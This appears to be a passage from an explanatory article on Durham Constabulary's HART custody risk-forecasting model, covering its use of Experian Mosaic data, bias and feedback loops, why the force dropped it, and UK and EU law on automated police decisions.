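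Officers also did not see all of these forecasts. Urwin's thesis, dated December 2016, says custody staff had no access to them. ITPro later reported that Urwin expected HART to go live within two or three months, and IBTimes UK reported that the force would randomise access to measure HART's effect. Forecasts that officers did not see could account for several thousand of the total, since the 2016 comparison alone produced about 17 usable cases a day.

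The forecasts were in use by 2019, when Durham's rules for Checkpoint required a moderate score. In August 2020, Police Oracle's *Police staff manager wins award for work on risk assessment tool* described HART as a system "used by custody officers". No published figures show how often officers saw a forecast or changed their minds because of one.

### Why Durham stopped using HART

Thompson reports that the force stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project finished. The reason given was the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model so it met ethical and legal standards.

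Fair Trials quotes the same reason but says that Durham used the model until 2021. Kent and colleagues also give 2021, but they cite Fair Trials for the force's explanation, so they may have taken the date from there too. September 2020 is more precise and seems more likely to be right. The figures released to Fair Trials may have covered financial years, with the last running from April 2020 to March 2021.

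The force's explanation is believable. Urwin had warned in 2016 that Durham would need to weigh the cost of monitoring and rebuilding HART, and the model's accuracy fell as its data aged. Fair Trials pointed out the irony that police forces usually adopt such tools to save money and time.

Durham may also have stopped using HART because the results were disappointing, although the force did not say so. The last two-year follow-up in Barnes's trial ended in October 2019, almost a year before the force reportedly stopped using the tool. Durham could therefore have known by then that HART was barely more accurate overall than its own officers.

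## The arguments over consumer data and prediction in policing

Some objections to HART apply only to models that use data like Mosaic, while others apply to any attempt to forecast what a suspect will do.

### Address data, poverty and ethnicity

HART had no information about a suspect's income or race, but an address can be a proxy, a predictor that stands in for a trait the model does not record. The developers accepted this in the case of poverty, writing in a passage quoted by Fair Trials that predictors such as postcode "could be viewed as indirectly related to measures of community deprivation". Grace (2023) writes in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom* that Mosaic data can also be a proxy for ethnicity. Leaving race off the list of predictors does not solve this because, as Kent and colleagues point out, a complex model such as HART can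 pick up the same patterns from the remaining predictors.

HART learned from arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on who offends. A link between poverty and its forecasts might be defensible if poorer suspects reoffended more, but arrest records could show that pattern even if they did not. The invented figures below illustrate this with two districts where people offend equally but police patrol one more heavily.

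| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Former suspects followed for two years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who offend again | 400 | 400 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police catch | 60% | 30% |
| Number arrested again | 240 | 120 |
| Reoffending rate the model learns | 24% | 12% |

The model would rate people from district A as twice as likely to reoffend, although the true rate is 40% in both districts. A test on new cases would not expose the mistake, because it would also use arrests to measure reoffending.

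The shift in patrols that Oswald and colleagues warned of could make such an error grow. Suppose police respond to the forecasts by moving patrols from B to A, and now catch 75% of reoffenders in A but only 15% in B. They would make 300 arrests in A and 60 in B. A new model built from these arrests would rate people from A as five times as risky as people from B, which would seem to justify moving even more patrols. In their 2018 paper, Oswald and colleagues call this "a kind of feedback loop". Chapman, Grylls and colleagues used artificial crime records in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* to show that the choice of model can be enough to start such a loop, even without biased data.

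HART fits this description poorly because it guided decisions about people already in custody and did not direct patrols. If patrols stay where they are, a rebuilt model learns the same 24% and 12% again, so the unfairness to people from district A continues but does not grow. The version of HART that used Mosaic was also built entirely on data from before the tool was in use, so HART's forecasts cannot have distorted that data.

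HART's forecasts could also have affected later versions of the model. Urwin expected a high-risk forecast to bring intensive police attention, which could lead to more arrests and a longer record for the next forecast. A high-risk forecast also made a suspect ineligible for Checkpoint. If the scheme reduces reoffending, suspects who missed it would return to custody more often, making the forecast look correct. Successful help has the opposite effect, because it makes a reasonable forecast look like a mistake. Durham has published nothing that shows which effect was larger.

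Uneven policing probably distorts the figures for minor offences more than those for murder or serious violence, which police are more likely to hear about wherever they happen. In HART, the distortion would therefore have been greatest between the low and moderate classes, where any arrest counted. But a suspect whose address raised the forecast from low to moderate became eligible for Checkpoint, so the bias could sometimes help the suspect. This complicates a legal challenge, because someone claiming race discrimination through postcodes would have to show less favourable treatment, as Babuta and Oswald explain in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*. That is hard to show when the treatment is missing out on a voluntary scheme.

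The best reply to the argument about ethnicity is that 97% of the people Durham arrested were white. If the same share applied to custody events in 2013, only about 450 involved people who weren't white. Bias against those suspects would be just as serious, and it would be hard to detect in so few cases. The reply also doesn't address the argument about poverty, which was stronger in Durham but has less legal support because the Equality Act 2010 covers race but not poverty.

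Removing a predictor can also make a model less accurate. If people at some kinds of address do reoffend more, a model without that information will rate some of them too low and other people too high. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* quotes the developers' further argument that where a suspect lives "may be a relevant factor because of the aims of the intervention". Kent and colleagues say that no tool built on criminal records can be free of bias, and they recommend finding out how each predictor works in the model before deciding whether to keep it. That advice is sensible, but following it requires developers to show what a predictor adds, which Durham never did for Mosaic.

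### Commercial data and the Experian rulings

A second objection would apply even if Mosaic codes were perfectly accurate. People who filled in a shopping survey or joined a website for new parents had no reason to expect that their answers would help police assess suspects. Under purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose should not use it for an unrelated one. Babuta and Oswald also raise the practical problem that a force relying on outside suppliers can lose track of where its data came from and what standards it met.

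Experian's best defence is that HART received only a code and no one's survey answers. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Charles Butterworth, an Experian managing director, also told MPs that the company tested the likely effects of every new product on consumers. Such tests can only cover uses that the company foresees. Butterworth added that the danger lay less in algorithms than in the people who used them, which leaves much of the responsibility with customers such as Durham.

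In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Experian to tell people directly that its marketing business held their data and how it used the data, and to stop using information from its credit bureau for direct marketing. Experian appealed. In February 2023 the First-tier Tribunal sided with the company on most points, but found that it had broken the law by failing to notify roughly 5.3 million people whose data came from public sources such as the open electoral register. The tribunal replaced the regulator's order with a much narrower one about data from those sources. The regulator appealed, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed its case in April 2024.

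These rulings make it harder to argue that Experian's profiling was unlawful in general, but they did not decide whether police could use the profiles to forecast crime. In deciding what to require of Experian, the First-tier Tribunal gave weight to how mild the consequences were, since the worst likely result was an unwanted marketing leaflet. That reasoning does little to justify police use of the profiles, because a wrong forecast from HART could deny a suspect the chance to avoid a conviction.

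The rulings also applied a law that took effect on 25 May 2018. If Big Brother Watch's date is right, Durham had dropped Mosaic about four weeks earlier, so its use in HART fell under the Data Protection Act 1998. No court seems to have ruled on whether that use was lawful.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened the rules on reuse. It lets organisations reuse personal data for certain listed purposes, including preventing crime, without showing that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill for Committee Stage* (2025) objected that ministers could add to the list with little parliamentary scrutiny.

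### The custody officer as a safeguard

Durham told its critics in 2018 that a custody officer always made the final decision. Oswald and colleagues had given a good reason for leaving the decision to officers, who could see records from other forces and knew things about suspects that were not in the model's data.

An officer is a weak safeguard, however, if the forecast shapes what the officer thinks. Babuta and Oswald describe "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer and discount other evidence. One police officer they interviewed worried that a risk score gets "into the head" of the person deciding. Another said that colleagues often disagreed with their force's algorithm, and welcomed the disagreement. Officers in Durham also disagreed with HART in the 2016 comparison, but they had not seen its forecasts, so the comparison does not show whether they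 would have resisted them.

Kent and colleagues cite research in which professionals who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. They want officers to overrule a forecast only because of something the tool does not take into account, and to record their reason. By that standard, an officer could reasonably overrule HART because of a conviction in another part of the country, which the model did not include, but not because the suspect was young, since the model already included age.

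The rules for Checkpoint raise a more basic problem because, if officers could not waive the requirement for a moderate score, HART alone had already removed one of their options. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, and nobody seems to have tested the point for Checkpoint.

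The Data Protection Act 2018 barred police from making a decision solely by computer if it harmed a person's legal position or significantly affected them, unless another law required or authorised it. Where a law did allow such a decision, the force had to notify the person, who could ask for a human to reconsider it.

Since February 2026, the 2025 Act has let police make most significant decisions by computer alone, provided they have measures to inform people and let them contest the result. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity, religion or health. Police can also keep an automated decision secret to avoid harming an investigation, as long as a human reviews it as soon as reasonably practicable. The government argued that notifying people could tip off suspects, and it expected automated decisions to become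 more common.

The Act tightens the rules in one respect. It treats a decision as automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so a force cannot avoid them by having an officer approve every score without thinking. Big Brother Watch welcomed this wording in the parallel rules for other organisations, but objected that ministers could decide what counts as meaningful.

The briefing says HART used postcodes "to inform charging decisions" and lists it among several police systems that the group had challenged, but does not mention Mosaic in that passage. HART is an awkward example of what the bill would allow, because neither the old restriction nor the new rules apply if officers really made the decisions. It better illustrates the risk of proxies for sensitive data. A postcode is not legally sensitive data, so a fully automated version of HART could use one without triggering the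 remaining restriction. A Mosaic label such as "Asian Heritage" might be treated differently, since it nearly states a person's ethnicity.

### Regulation or a ban

HART's developers and their academic partners believed the police should be able to try unproven algorithms for a limited time under controlled conditions. Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist for this, called ALGO-CARE after the initials of its headings.

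| Heading | Main question for the police force |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does a human officer keep control of the decision? |
| Lawful | Is the use of the data necessary and proportionate? |
| Granularity | Is the data detailed and sound enough for the purpose? |
| Ownership | Can the force inspect and change the algorithm and data? |
| Challengeable | Do people learn that police used the tool, and can auditors check it for bias? |
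| Accuracy | Can the force justify the errors and keep testing for them? |
| Responsible | Is the tool fair, open and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can someone explain how each factor affects the result? |

Mosaic does badly on the checklist's granularity question, which is whether a force has avoided "broad-brush" groups. Its 66 types covered more than 27 million UK households, an average of over 400,000 each, and HART then grouped the less common types together. Mosaic was still more specific than the outward postcode.

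The same heading covers whether the source and quality of the data are "sufficiently sound". Experian admits that its profiles are partly wrong. They may be accurate enough for choosing where to send leaflets, but they are a poor basis for a decision about a suspect. Because Experian revises its types, a force would also have to check that a new suspect's code came from the same edition as the codes in its old cases. Otherwise, the model might apply patterns from one kind of household to another.

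The "Ownership" questions in the ALGO-CARE checklist cover contracts that might limit scrutiny. Durham could count how often people with each Mosaic code reoffended, but Mosaic was a commercial product and the force did not control how Experian assigned the codes. An honest review would probably have led Durham to leave Mosaic out, or at least to test HART without it. But ALGO-CARE is a list of questions, with no penalty for a bad answer. Oswald and colleagues wrote it while Mosaic was still in HART.

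Fair Trials wants these systems banned instead. It argues that they always build past discrimination into new decisions, and that punishing people for what they might do is incompatible with the presumption of innocence. HART's forecasts did not determine guilt, and Checkpoint already required an admission or enough evidence to charge. But a forecast could help send one person to Checkpoint and another, who had committed the same offence, to court. Fair Trials also complained that suspects may never have known that an algorithm had influenced their case.

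Kent and colleagues replied in June 2026 that police without a tool still have to judge risk, and that people do this inconsistently and with biases that are hard to inspect. They cite a review of 31 studies that generally found risk tools more accurate than unaided judgement, and conclude that an imperfect tool is "often better than using no tool". Durham Constabulary made a similar case to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* inquiry, warning MPs against demanding "some hypothetical perfection".

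This is a good argument against banning every risk tool, but a weaker defence of HART. The model was barely more accurate overall than Durham's officers, and in *RUDI*, a guide for police forces that build such models, Sayer (2025) notes that independent evaluations are rare and the benefits often unclear. Durham could also have avoided relying on predictions, whether from officers or a model, by offering Checkpoint to everyone who had committed a suitable offence and needed help with problems such as drink or debt. Kent and colleagues themselves distinguish between assessing someone's risk and assessing what help would benefit them. HART assessed only risk, although Checkpoint was meant to provide help.

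The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Oswald and colleagues accepted that some decisions affect people so deeply that algorithms should have no part in them, such as those affecting the right to life or a fair trial. Kent and colleagues want independent testing before a force adopts a tool, regular checks for bias and a national body to set minimum standards. Grace argues for a statutory code that courts could enforce, and cites a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague against a system for detecting benefit fraud. The court ruled against it partly because people could not see how it had assessed them and so could not defend themselves.

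The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report of May 2018 recorded praise for HART from the police inspectorate, which thought that wider use of the technology could save officers' time. It also recorded a warning that HART might miss dangerous offenders because it ignored crimes in other areas. The committee observed that algorithms in criminal justice may benefit the people who use them more than the people they assess, but it did not call for an end to HART. Citing Urwin, it listed criminal history, age, gender and postcode as predictors but left out Mosaic, although Big Brother Watch had published its findings the month before. In *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, a summary of its recommendations, the committee asked for explanations clear enough to let a reasonable person challenge an algorithm's decision.

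In 2022, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for a compulsory register of police algorithms and a national body to certify them. Kent and colleagues were still arguing for a central regulator in 2026.

The UK has no general ban on predictive policing. Since February 2025, the EU has banned predictions of a person's offending that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. That ban would probably have allowed the tool, because most of HART's predictors concerned the suspect's criminal record and an officer made the final decision. Every police force in England and Wales still uses a risk assessment system for registered sex offenders that combines a statistical score with an officer's judgement.
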